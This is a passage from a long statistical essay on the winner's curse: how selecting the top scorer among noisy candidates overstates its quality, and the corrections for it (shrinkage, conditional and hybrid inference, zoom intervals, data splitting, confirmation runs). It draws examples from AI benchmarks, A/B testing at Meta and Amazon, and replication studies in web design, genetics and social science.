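These results assume that a candidate's error is independent of its quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If quality and noise are jointly normal and quality varies more than noise, expected quality still rises without limit as the score rises, and the dependence changes only the rate. For example, when quality has variance 2 and noise has variance 1, two thirds of a very high score is real if the two are independent. A covariance of −0.5 raises that share to three quarters, and a covariance of +0.5 lowers it to five eighths.

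Heavy-tailed errors do more harm when they depend on quality. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, low-quality candidates are the most likely to have huge errors, and the expected quality of the top scorers falls to the lowest possible value. Under Theorem 5, the winner is still as good as an average candidate. Something like Majka and El-Mhamdi's example could happen in research if the teams with the weakest ideas also ran the most careless evaluations.

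Even normally distributed noise can mislead when its size depends on quality. Kwa and co-authors describe candidates whose quality has a standard deviation of 1. Those within one unit of the average receive noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the others receive none. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from candidates near the average, so a top scorer's expected quality never rises much above 1, however high the score.

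### A few broken evaluations

Rare errors can determine the winner even when noise doesn't follow a power law. Suppose 1,000 candidates compete, with true quality and ordinary noise each having a standard deviation of 1 (s = e = 1), and a bug in the scoring code adds 10 to the scores of ten candidates regardless of their quality. Without the bug, the winner would score 4.6 above the average candidate, with a true lead of 2.3. With the bug, the winner is almost certainly the highest-scoring of the ten affected candidates. Its measured lead is 10 + 1.54 × √2, or about 12.2, and its true lead is 1.54 / √2, or about 1.1.

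The bug affects only 1% of the candidates, but it halves the winner's true quality and raises the overstatement of its lead from 2.3 to 11.1. The other 990 candidates have almost no influence on the choice. The bug would hardly show in the average score over all the candidates, since it adds only 0.1.

Adding candidates can make the choice worse. If each candidate independently has a 1% chance of receiving the extra 10 points, at least one receives them about 10% of the time with ten candidates and 63% of the time with 100. The winner's average true lead falls from 0.99 with ten candidates to 0.77 with 100. It rises again with even more candidates, because several receive the extra points and compete with one another, but it stays far below the lead expected from an evaluation without the extra points.

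New test questions do not remove a bug if evaluators run them through the same faulty code. A plausibility check can help, as it did at Wikimedia. But when quality has a heavy tail, real outliers account for much of the progress, and a strict cut-off would reject them too.

### Why the second best can be better

In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model in which the highest performers do not have the highest expected ability. Liu and Tsay (2023) explain why in *A normative theory of luck*. Performance depends on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when listeners buy a song because others have bought it. The strength of this feedback varies much more than ability does. The very top performers therefore tend to be people who had early luck and strong feedback, and those just below them have the highest expected ability.

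Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts that appeared in the US Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. A hit's popularity is real, unlike a benchmark score inflated by noise, but it overstates how well the same act will do next.

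A simpler model with no feedback shows the same reversal. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulate firms whose skill is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A firm's performance is its skill plus noise from a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a very heavy tail. A firm that performs at 1.6 has a 72% chance of being highly skilled, the highest chance at any level of performance. The chance falls to 59% at a performance of 6 and 53% at 20. If the noise were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a firm that performed at 6 would have a 99.6% chance of being highly skilled.

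They then let 50 such firms compete, replacing the worst tenth with new firms in every period. When each firm kept its initial luck, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards one half, because only extremely lucky firms survived for long. When the simulation drew new noise in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising, even though the noise had the same heavy tail, because a firm then had to pass many separate tests and could seldom do so by luck alone. The equivalent in research is to compare methods repeatedly on fresh data instead of reusing one selection set.

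### Which case fits AI research

Ordinary sampling noise in AI benchmarks has a light tail. A score on 500 tasks is an average of 500 results, each between 0 and 1, so its noise is close to normal and cannot push the score above 100%. Luck in the choice of questions therefore cannot by itself produce the limit in Theorem 5. Noise across a research field can have a heavier tail, because some teams test on thousands of tasks and others on a few dozen. Rare large errors can also come from leaked test questions, graders that accept wrong answers and scoring bugs, including those in experiments that AI agents run.

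Some direct evidence comes from a reward model that Kwa and co-authors used to score 16,000 answers from a language model. The scores were approximately normal. A light-tailed sum rarely has a heavy-tailed part, so this suggests that the reward model's errors were light-tailed too. Results for random strings of text were less clear, and a search for unusually high scores could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts. The evidence is also limited to 2024 reward models scoring ordinary answers, and it does not cover bugs in an evaluation.

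It is harder to judge how heavy the tail of true quality is in AI research. The Bing results make it plausible that a few ideas account for most of the gains, and the 2019 paper cites similar evidence from Facebook and eBay. But whether an improvement is an outlier depends on the scale of measurement. One that cuts the cost of training tenfold could be an extreme outlier in cost but add only two points to a benchmark on which the old method already scored 97%.

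Real effects and errors may well both have heavy tails. An extreme result is then usually either a real breakthrough or a broken evaluation, and rarely a mix of the two. Suppose that both tails follow power laws with the same exponent, and that real effects above any high level are four times as common as errors above it. About 80% of extreme results would then be almost fully real, and the rest would be almost worthless. Shrinking every extreme result by a fifth would correct the average but misstate nearly every individual result, so a reader would learn much more from checking the evaluation.

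The scores alone are not enough to tell whether true quality or noise has the heavier tail. Azevedo and colleagues note that analysts can recover the distribution of true quality if they know the distribution of the noise, and otherwise need further data or assumptions. Repeated runs of one method with different random seeds show part of the noise directly, if there are enough runs to reveal rare failures. Another approach, which the 2019 paper credits to Dominic Coey and Tom Cunningham, is to split each experiment randomly in two and use one half to predict the other. If quality has the heavy tail, candidates with extreme scores in one half will also have them in the other. If the extreme scores come from heavy-tailed noise that is independent in the two halves, most will not recur.

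A faulty grader or a leaked set of questions can raise scores on both halves, so agreement between them does not prove that a gain is real. Detecting such an error requires testing the winner on new questions with separately written scoring code, and reading a sample of its answers. If 990 of a laboratory's 1,000 variants score within a few points of one another and the other ten score far higher, those ten deserve inspection before anyone reports the best of them.

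## Correcting the winner's score without new data

If the losers' results are available, a statistician can correct the winner's score without running another test. The most common method is shrinkage, which pulls every measured effect towards the average. Other methods calculate which true values are compatible with the winner having won.

### Shrinkage step by step

Suppose a laboratory has tested many methods on one benchmark. The measured effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and repeated runs show that the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Shrinkage then takes four steps:

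1. Square the measured spread to get the total variance, which is 4.
2. Subtract the noise variance, 2.25. The remaining 1.75 is the variance of the true effects.
3. Divide 1.75 by 4 to get the reliability, 0.44.
4. Multiply each candidate's distance from the average by the reliability.

A winner that measured 4 points above the average therefore has an estimated true lead of about 1.75 points. If true effects and noise are both normally distributed, the true lead has a standard deviation of about 1 point around that estimate. The 95% range is −0.2 to 3.7 points, so the winner could be slightly worse than the average candidate.

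Statisticians call this procedure empirical Bayes. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of the true effects the analyst considers plausible before seeing a candidate's result. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the candidates' scores.

The answer depends heavily on the noise estimate. If the noise were 1.2 points, the reliability would be 0.64 and the winner's corrected estimate would be 2.6 points. The measured spread is also uncertain when there are few candidates. An error of one standard error in the total variance moves the reliability to 0.34 or 0.51 with 100 candidates, and to 0 or 0.62 with 10. At a reliability of 0, the scores vary no more than noise alone would make them, and the procedure gives every candidate the same value. Berman and colleagues warn of this weakness, and also that shrinkage underestimates a candidate that really is far better than the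 rest.

### When shrinkage changes the ranking

If all candidates have the same noise, step 4 multiplies every lead by the same number, so the order doesn't change. With any other prior, a higher score still means a higher expected true effect, as long as the noise is normal and equally large for all candidates.

When noise differs between candidates, each candidate's reliability is calculated from its own noise variance. Suppose method A scores 4 points above the average with noise of 2.5 points, and method B scores 3 points above it with noise of 0.5. The variance of the true effects is 1.75, as before. A's reliability is 0.22, so its estimated lead is 0.9 points. B's reliability is 0.88 and its estimated lead is 2.6 points, so B is the better choice.

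The candidates' ranking can also change when they belong to groups that differ in typical quality, because the analyst pulls each score towards the average of its own group.

### Does a Bayesian need a further correction?

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that a Bayesian does not have to correct for selection. A Bayesian reports the posterior, which is the distribution of the true effect given the data. Anyone who has the data can already see which candidate won, so being told that it won cannot change the posterior.

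Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that keeping only the experiments whose measured effect passes a threshold doesn't change the posterior for the true effect. Suppose a tenth of all experiments pass. Each passing measured effect is then ten times as common among the experiments that pass as among all experiments, and so is each combination of that measured effect with a true effect. The posterior is the frequency of the combination divided by the frequency of the measured effect, so the factor of ten cancels.

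This argument requires the right prior. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) point out that a posterior estimate is too high for some true effects and too low for others, and that these errors balance only if true effects follow the assumed prior. They examined estimates of how much children from poorer families in different US neighbourhoods earn as adults. Researchers usually apply empirical Bayes to such data with a normal prior, which fits these neighbourhoods imperfectly. In simulations based on 50 metropolitan areas, the resulting intervals for the top neighbourhoods contained the true value between 1% and a little over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

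The argument also fails for some kinds of selective reporting. Mudd and colleagues, drawing on work by Daniel Yekutieli and others, write that even a Bayesian with a good prior needs a further correction if a company tests one change many times and keeps only the tests that passed. No such correction is needed if the company tests many different changes once each and estimates the effects of those that passed.

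Suppose the change has no effect, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the company keeps only results above 1.96. The kept results average 2.34. A Bayesian who mistakes them for the complete record will become more certain, as they accumulate, that the effect is about 2.34. The chance of passing the cutoff no longer cancels, because it depends on the effect being estimated. The correct analysis divides the probability of each kept result by the chance of passing, calculating both for each possible true effect.

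Both situations occur in AI research. A team that reports a complete table of different methods, each tested once, is like the company that tests many changes. A team that runs one method with twenty random seeds and reports only the best run is like the company that keeps only the passing tests. Shrinking that team's score as if it came from a single run would not remove enough of the overstatement.

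### Corrections that need no prior

Andrews and colleagues don't need to choose a prior. Their conditional method uses the fact that the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. If the noise is normal and independent, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The method's estimate is the true value that would make the observed score the median of this truncated distribution. The estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever candidate wins.

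The correction depends on the winner's lead over the runner-up. The table gives both in standard deviations of the winner's noise.

| Lead over the runner-up | Amount subtracted from the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | less than 0.01 |

The method barely lowers a clear winner's score, but in a close race it can subtract far more than luck could plausibly have added. A score just above the cut-off is typical of a candidate that won despite a very low true value, so the method can estimate a very low true value for a narrow winner. The confidence intervals also become extremely wide in close races, and their average length is infinite.

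"Inference on Winners" therefore recommends a hybrid method. The first step is to compute a range wide enough to contain the winner's true value at least 99.5% of the time, whichever candidate wins. For 100 candidates with equal noise, this range extends about 4.1 noise standard deviations on either side of the score. The second step applies the conditional method on the assumption that the true value lies inside this range, which limits the correction. However, the hybrid interval is guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time only on average over all possible winners, not for each winner separately.

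Without correction, the neighbourhood data suggested that children who grew up in the top neighbourhoods ended up 12.25 percentile points higher in the income distribution than those in the average neighbourhood where families with housing vouchers lived. The hybrid method reduced this estimate to 10.27 points and the conditional method to 8.19. The average 95% interval was 1.13 points wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional one.

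### A job-training programme that failed to replicate

Andrews and colleagues also re-examined JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for young Americans who had dropped out of high school. It ran at 13 sites from 1985 to 1988. At 12 of them, the effects on earnings were small and statistically insignificant. At the other, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years combined. The US Department of Labor then had 12 other sites copy the San Jose programme. Participants at these new sites earned $1,135 less than the control group, with a standard error of about $1,300. At the four sites that copied the programme most faithfully, they earned $1,556 less.

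In simulations based on the trial, with realistic differences between sites, the winning site's estimate was typically almost $2,000 too high. But when the authors applied the conditional and hybrid methods to the actual results, the San Jose estimate changed by at most $3, because its lead over the other sites was so large. The corrected range they predicted for the result of a replication with the same true effect contained only positive values. They concluded that the programme really had worked better in San Jose, perhaps because of the centre's close ties to local employers.

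The analysis uses reconstructed standard errors because the originals have been lost. Its conclusion would hold unless the true standard errors were at least 1.7 times as large as the reconstructed ones. With standard errors that large, the San Jose result would not have reached the significance level that the original evaluators reported.

Shrinkage would have given a very different answer. By the paper's estimate, the true effects of the sites varied about half as much as the measured effects, which implies a reliability of little more than a quarter. Applying that reliability to every site would remove almost three quarters of San Jose's lead over the average site and make the failed replication much less surprising. The methods disagree because shrinkage uses the other 12 sites as evidence of what any site can achieve, whereas the conditional method uses them only to determine the score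 San Jose had to beat.

Two facts favour the smaller correction. Thirteen sites are too few to estimate a prior well, and the San Jose centre had also produced large gains in a separate randomised trial with single mothers. Without that trial, the choice between the two corrections would depend mostly on whether one expects a few sites to be exceptional, the question about tails from the previous section.

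The correction can be larger. The 2019 version of *Inference on Winners* applied its methods to an experiment on charitable giving, in which a donor offered to match other people's gifts on various terms. For the most successful terms, the corrected estimates fell below the lower end of the uncorrected 95% interval.

### Concentrating on close competitors

The conditional and hybrid methods need approximately normal noise and an estimate of how the candidates' errors are related. That relation is hard to establish on a leaderboard where all models answer the same questions. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the zoom correction, which works even if the relation is unknown.

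The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error equally among the candidates. For a 95% interval with 100 candidates, each candidate gets a 0.05% chance of error. With normal noise, the winner's interval then extends 3.48 noise standard deviations on either side of its score, compared with 1.96 for a single candidate. This interval is wider than necessary if most of the candidates had no real chance of winning.

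The simpler version of the zoom correction starts with the lowest-scoring candidate and works upwards. To find the lower end of the interval, it drops a candidate if it trails the winner by more than four times the current half-width. It then deducts a tiny amount from the permitted chance of error for the risk of dropping that candidate, and divides the rest among the remaining candidates. For the upper end, the gap only has to be twice the half-width, because the winner's score is more likely to be too high than too low.

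Suppose five of the 100 candidates are close together and the other 95 trail by 20 noise standard deviations. The method drops the 95, and the interval extends 2.58 standard deviations on either side. If one candidate is far ahead of the others, the interval approaches the uncorrected one.

The zoom correction drops candidates only when they are very far behind. In this example, the first candidate to be dropped must trail by almost 14 noise standard deviations, or about 28 percentage points on the 500-task test from earlier sections. When the scores are close together, the correction is therefore no better than Bonferroni. It also produces only an interval, so anyone who needs a single corrected number must get it another way.

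Zrnic and Fithian tried the zoom correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. They used 2024 data and a 90% confidence level. When models were ranked by the share of comparisons they won, Bonferroni left nine that could be the best and the zoom correction left six. When they were ranked by the site's strength rating, which accounts for the opponents each model faced, Bonferroni left two and the zoom correction left one. For image-recognition models ranked by how often their first guess was right, both methods left the same three candidates.

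When the noise is normal and its structure is known, the hybrid method usually gives the narrowest intervals. It is weakest when many candidates had no real chance of winning, because its first step accounts for all of them. Zrnic and Fithian suggest using the zoom correction for that step, an idea they credit to Isaiah Andrews.

### Tests at Meta and Amazon

Technology companies run thousands of A/B tests and keep the results of the losers, so they are well placed to use shrinkage. They particularly need it because they judge teams and set budgets by adding up the measured gains of all the features they launch. The winner's curse biases nearly every one of those gains upward, so the errors accumulate, whereas random errors would tend to cancel.

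Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, applied four-step shrinkage to Amazon's tests from 2023. He assumed that Amazon had launched every feature that met its standard criteria on one measure of customer engagement. After shrinkage, the estimated effects of the launched features added up to 41% of the sum of their measured effects.

The correction also changed the comparison between teams. Two product groups had contributed 7.0% and 7.3% of the measured total. Shrinkage left 29% of the measured value of the first group's launches and 58% of the second's, so the second group appeared to have achieved twice as much.

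Kessler had no repeated tests to check these estimates against, so the 41% shows only how far the two methods disagree. In his simulations, which used the noise levels of real Amazon tests and deliberately wrong priors, shrinkage had a smaller bias than the raw sum unless the true effects varied more than twice as much as the prior assumed. His 95% interval for the total, from 39% to 43%, is too narrow because it treats the estimated prior as exact.

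Mudd and colleagues at Meta, who had data from repeated tests, developed a method called Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage. It addresses the main weakness of a normal prior, which shrinks every result by the same fraction, however large the result. The hybrid method lets each result influence its own prior. It uses a prior variance of (x² + τ)/4, where x is the new result, measured from zero, and τ is the variance of true effects estimated from past experiments. A large result therefore gets a wider prior and loses only a small fraction of its size.

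The next table compares the two methods for noise and true effects that both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Measured effect | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 3 | 5.41 |
| 12 | 6 | 11.68 |

For large results, these estimates are close to those that Tweedie's formula gave for quality with a power-law tail. The method implicitly assumes that most ideas have small effects and a few have very large ones. If true effects are normally distributed, ordinary shrinkage is better, as the Meta simulations confirm. In those simulations, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction when the tails were very heavy, while the hybrid method beat the uncorrected scores at every tail weight tested.

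The test on real data used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with the same treatment on new samples. The uncorrected results differed from the repeated results by an average of 1.280 thousandths of the metric's relative change. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this error by 12%, to 1.121, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%, to 1.012. Part of the error comes from noise in the repetitions, which no correction can predict, so both methods must have removed a larger share of the correctable error than these percentages show.

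This was probably a mild test of the winner's curse. In a shorter version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that the uncorrected 90% intervals were right 92% of the time, about as often as the corrected ones. Strong selection would have made the uncorrected intervals fail more often. The comparison therefore supports shrinkage as a way to predict repeated results, but it gives little evidence of how well shrinkage works for the single best result out of hundreds.

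### Better numbers and better decisions

A more accurate estimate does not always lead to a better choice. Berman and colleagues compared nine methods in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. They also simulated tests of two to ten options with 5,700 visitors, based on data from the testing platform Optimizely. They estimate that 82% of the variants tested there have no effect.

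No method had the smallest error in every case. When the two options were equally good or moderately different, the least biased estimates of the winner's value came from choosing a winner on one half of the data and measuring it on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. When the options differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected score was as good as any correction. In the Optimizely simulations, shrinkage had the smallest mean squared error when there were few options, but as the number of options grew, corrections based on resampling the data came to have a smaller error than shrinkage.

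Regret is the loss from choosing an inferior option. Picking the highest raw score, using all the data, led to no more regret than any alternative. Many corrections lower the winner's score only after the choice, so they cannot affect regret. Methods that set part of the data aside choose the wrong option more often.

These simulations gave every option about the same number of participants. When some options are measured more precisely than others, shrinkage can improve the choice itself, as it did for methods A and B. The corrected score also matters when the choice depends on something outside the contest. Suppose that adopting the winner in the first example is worthwhile only if it gains more than 2.5 points. Its measured lead of 4 points over an average method already in use would justify the change, but its corrected lead of 1.75 would not. A company dividing its budget between teams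 also needs corrected scores, as does a reader who wants to know how fast a field is advancing.

Berman and colleagues point out that many corrections for bias also make the estimate more variable. A company may then be unable to tell whether the winner beats its current version, and may reject a real improvement.

### What a reader of one paper lacks

All these corrections use information about the losers. Shrinkage requires the average and spread of all the candidates' scores, along with the noise. The conditional method requires at least the runner-up's score, and the zoom correction requires every candidate's distance from the winner. The developers of a new method usually have these figures, but a reader of their paper sees only the winning score and the scores of a few earlier methods, often without any measure of the noise.

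Collecting many published results does not solve the problem if only good results are published. In the first example, the measured spread was 2 points and the noise was 1.5. Suppose that journals accept only methods that measure more than 2 points above the average. The published results then average 3.05 points above it, with a standard deviation of 0.9, which is less than the noise. An analyst who applied the four steps to them would find a reliability of zero and estimate every published method at 3.05 points, although their true average is 1.33. The scores vary so little because the filter removed the low ones, but the analyst would wrongly conclude that the methods are equally good.

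A reader can instead borrow a prior from elsewhere, as Meta does when it estimates τ from past experiments. For AI research, this would require a collection of earlier claims, including unsuccessful ones, whose effects someone has measured again on fresh data.

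## Measuring the winner again, and what replications outside AI found

Testing the winner again on new data gives an unbiased estimate of its true value without a prior, the losers' scores or a count of the candidates. The winner was chosen before the new data arrived, so the new noise averages zero whichever candidate won. This holds for any distribution of noise, provided that an ordinary measurement is unbiased. Heavy tails make a single re-test less reliable, but they do not bias it.

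This guarantee is easy to lose. If a laboratory re-tests its top five candidates and reports the best of the five new scores, it is again picking a winner from noisy scores. With five equally good candidates, the reported score would be too high by 1.16 noise standard deviations on average. Bias also returns if the laboratory publishes only the re-tests that went well, or keeps consulting one held-out set while it revises its system.

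Averaging the old score with the new one keeps half of the old score's bias. With 100 candidates and a standard deviation of 1 for both true quality and noise (s = e = 1), the winner's first score is 1.77 too high, so the average of two equally precise scores is still 0.89 too high.

### What a fresh measurement costs

A laboratory that sets data aside for measuring the winner has less data for choosing it. In the same example, if the laboratory chooses on all its data, the winner's true lead over the average candidate is 1.77. If it chooses on half the data, the noise variance doubles from 1 to 2, and the winner's true lead falls to 2.51/√3, or 1.45. The other half then gives an unbiased estimate of that lead, with a noise standard deviation of 1.41. Splitting the data therefore reduces the winner's true lead by 0.32, or 18%.

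This design wastes most of the held-out half on unneeded results for the 99 losers. A separate confirmation run measures only the winner. Suppose the laboratory has 100 units of testing, and one unit measures one candidate with a noise standard deviation of 1. The table compares four ways to allocate them.

| Use of the 100 units | Winner's true lead | Noise in the fresh estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All for choosing | 1.77 | no fresh estimate |
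| Half of each candidate's data held out | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| A tenth of each candidate's data held out | 1.73 | 3.16 |
| 90 for choosing, then 10 on the winner alone | 1.73 | 0.32 |

The last two plans produce equally good winners, but the confirmation run measures its winner ten times as precisely.

This advantage depends on whether the team is short of computing time or test questions. Running only the winner on extra questions takes little computing time. But if test questions are scarce, each one saved for the winner could have been used to compare all the candidates, so the team chooses less reliably, as it does with a split.

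Because both halves of a random split come from the same population and period, any systematic drop between them comes from selection. A confirmation run happens later and perhaps elsewhere, so the effect itself may have changed. That makes it a better test of whether the result will last, but also makes a drop harder to interpret.

When no new data are available, analysts can extend the swapping of halves in the previous section to any number of parts. They choose a winner on all parts but one, measure it on the remaining part, repeat this for each part and average the results. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) applies this method to companies that want to know what their rule for launching new features is worth. The estimate is many times less biased than the sum of the winners' raw scores, but it has a small negative bias because each winner is chosen on only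 some of the data. In the example, the winner chosen on all the data is worth 1.77. The estimate averages 1.45 with two halves and 1.73 with ten parts, where each choice uses 90% of the data.

### Estimating the best attainable value

A research manager assessing a whole family of methods might want to know how good the best candidate is, whether or not it won. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, compared two ways to estimate this. The highest raw score is, on average, at least as high as the best true value, and it is too high unless the top scorer is always one of the truly best candidates. A split estimate never exceeds the best true value on average.

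On average, the split estimate cannot exceed the best candidate's true value. Each candidate has some probability of winning on the first part of the data, and if it wins, its score on the second part equals its true value on average. The split estimate's average is therefore the mean of the candidates' true values, weighted by their probabilities of winning. A weighted mean cannot exceed the largest value in it, and it is lower whenever an inferior candidate has some chance of winning. If all the candidates are equally good, the split estimate is exactly right on average.

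The shortfall can be larger than the bias that the split was meant to remove. Among the 100 candidates above, the truly best one leads the average by 2.51. The top raw score of 3.55 overstates that lead by 1.04, while the estimate from two halves, 1.45, understates it by 1.06. The 1.45 is still an unbiased estimate for the candidate that won on the first half.

In van Hasselt's simulations of internet advertising, the accuracy of the top raw score varied widely. When 1,000 ads all had a true click rate of 50% and 100 visitors each, the top raw score was more than 15 percentage points too high. In a more realistic setting, the true click rates were spread evenly between 2% and 5%, and the ads shared 300,000 visitors. There, the top raw score was the most accurate of the estimates he tried with 30 ads and the least accurate with 3,000.

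No estimator of the best value is unbiased in every case, even for two normal distributions. Bayesian estimates can be biased too. In van Hasselt's example, two options each succeed half the time, and each is tried twice. The higher of the two success rates averages 0.656. A Bayesian who assumes at first that all success rates are equally likely estimates the best at 0.658, which is slightly worse, because that prior implies that the better of two options is usually good.

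He argues that the direction of the error can matter more than its size. If someone tries many settings of an algorithm and the best raw score beats an existing method, luck alone may explain the result. A split estimate that beats the existing method is stronger evidence, because its bias tends to understate the algorithm's performance.

### Splitting does not remove a shared error

Fresh data correct the winner's curse only if they measure what the chosen option does. Many decision rules give different options to different people. A resettlement agency, for example, might send each refugee to the city where they are most likely to find work. Its records show how each refugee fared in only one city, so analysts fit a model to predict how each would have fared in the others. They then use that model to choose the cities, and often also to estimate how much employment will rise.

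Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that splitting the records may not help, even if analysts fit one model to choose an option and a separate one to score it. Suppose a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 1 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. The analysts have unlimited data on randomly chosen doses, but they fit a straight line through zero. The line fits very well, with a typical error of about 0.06, but it keeps rising to the end. The analysts therefore choose a dose of 1 and predict a benefit of 0.995, when the true benefit is 0. A second line fitted to separate data would be identical, so it would give the same wrong prediction.

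The straight line is misspecified, meaning no straight line matches the truth. More flexible models can avoid that, but with limited data they need regularization, a penalty that stops them from fitting noise. Where data are sparse, the penalty can pull two separately fitted models towards the same wrong answer. An optimizer will tend to pick the cases where that answer is too favorable.

Bastani and colleagues tested the problem on simulated refugees. They gave 43 cities and 33,000 past refugees realistic characteristics, but made employment depend on the person and the city separately. Since every city was full, no reassignment could raise the overall employment rate. Standard methods still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real matching systems range from 22% to 75%. The simulation does not show that those systems fail, and the team behind one of them has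 since estimated its gains without using a predictive model.

The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from ten years of *Management Science* that used data to improve a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 used a predictive model to evaluate the decision, and 35 of those 53 had used the same fitted model to choose it.

If past assignment was random, analysts can instead get an unbiased estimate by counting only the people who happened to receive the option that the new rule recommends, and giving more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. With 43 cities, few people qualify, and in the simulation the estimate was too noisy to be useful. This problem does not arise when comparing a few options that would each apply to everyone, as most A/B tests do, because the average result of each option is itself an unbiased measurement.

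### Eight large tests on websites

A replication is a confirmation run, often done by other people in another place. If the result shrinks, the winner's curse is one of several possible causes. To separate its effect from the others, we need to know how much shrinkage selection alone would produce.

*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large A/B tests of four popular design ideas: rounded buttons, page speed, changes to the coupon code field, and a main button that stays on screen while the visitor scrolls. The median test had 2.4 million users. Each test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a size fixed in advance, which ranged from 0.3% to 2.2% across the tests. All eight estimates were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant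 in the opposite direction.

The winner's curse can explain almost all of the drop from the original claim that rounded buttons increased clicks by 55%. The original test was so small that any significant increase had to measure at least about 52%, whatever the true effect. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true increase were 2%, which is generous for such a change, the test would have had a 3% chance of detecting it. A significant result would then have exaggerated the increase about 28 times, to about 56%.

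Their first three replications together give an estimated increase of 0.21%, which is not significantly different from zero. Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns*, added a fourth replication at a Russian wholesaler. It had 7.4 million users and found a change of −0.07%.

The original test counted clicks on a "Contact Us" button on an American startup's site, while most of the replications tested add-to-cart buttons. But the replication sites varied widely in country, products and typical click rates, and none showed an effect anywhere near 55%. Luck is therefore a much more likely explanation for the original result than something special about the startup's visitors.

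The other three patterns are harder to judge. In the project plan, Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2025) list the earlier claims that a delay of a tenth of a second changed revenue by 0.6%, that removing the coupon field produced a 7.8% gain, and that the persistent button raised purchases by an average of 3.6% over 14 tests with three million users in total. That last figure averages winning and losing tests, so a significance filter would inflate it only if the collection was missing some failures.

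The comparison is also less direct because the team used clicks and additions to the cart instead of revenue or purchases. Even with millions of users, the replications could not measure revenue or purchases precisely enough. The one significant reversal could be due to a real difference between sites or to chance. If none of the eight changes had any effect, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one significant result in the wrong direction.

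### Genetic studies with a second sample

Geneticists routinely do confirmation runs. In a genome-wide association study, they test a very large number of genetic variants for links to a trait such as height. They keep the variants whose link would arise by chance less than once in 20 million tests, then measure them again in other people. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, note that the second estimates tend to be lower than the first.

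The strict threshold, about 5.5 standard errors from zero, makes the bias much larger for weaker effects than for stronger ones. A variant with a true effect of 4 standard errors passes only 7% of the time, and when it does, its measured effect averages 5.9 standard errors, almost 50% too high. For a variant with a true effect of 7 standard errors, the exaggeration is about 2%.

Because this filter is explicit, researchers can calculate how many variants should replicate. *Genome-wide association study of cerebellar volume provides insights into heritable mechanisms* describes the procedure for 37 variants. The researchers correct each variant's effect for the winner's curse, calculate its chance of reaching significance in the second sample, and add up the chances. Suppose that all 37 effects were 4 times the second sample's standard error before correction and 3 times after it. Each variant's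 chance of replicating would fall from 98% to 85%, and the expected number of replications would fall from 36 to between 31 and 32. Five failures would then not suggest any further problem. In the actual study, the correction also used the second sample's results, so the expected number was not a fully independent prediction.

Similar comparisons across many studies give mixed results. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, collected 332 studies that had attempted replication, but most did not report enough data for the calculation. Findings in the rest replicated significantly less often than expected, even after correction for the winner's curse. This was partly because papers reported the largest replication sample size even though fewer people had data on some variants, which made the expected replication rate too high.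 Palmer and Pe'er conclude that the winner's curse explains much of the variation in replication when analysts account for it properly.

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, are less optimistic. They find that the winner's curse alone often does not explain replication rates, so they add a term for differences between studies, such as confounding. Confounding occurs when some other difference between people produces a false link or distorts a real one. A second sample with the same confounding would reproduce the error, so a successful replication does not rule out confounding.

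### Half the effect in the social sciences

The largest recent replication project in the social sciences appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* covers 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. The replicators used the original materials where they could and had each plan reviewed in advance. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 49% of the papers. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications.

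An earlier project repeated 100 psychology studies and published its results in 2015. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the average effect was half as large as in the original studies, and 36% of the replications were significant, compared with 97% of the originals.

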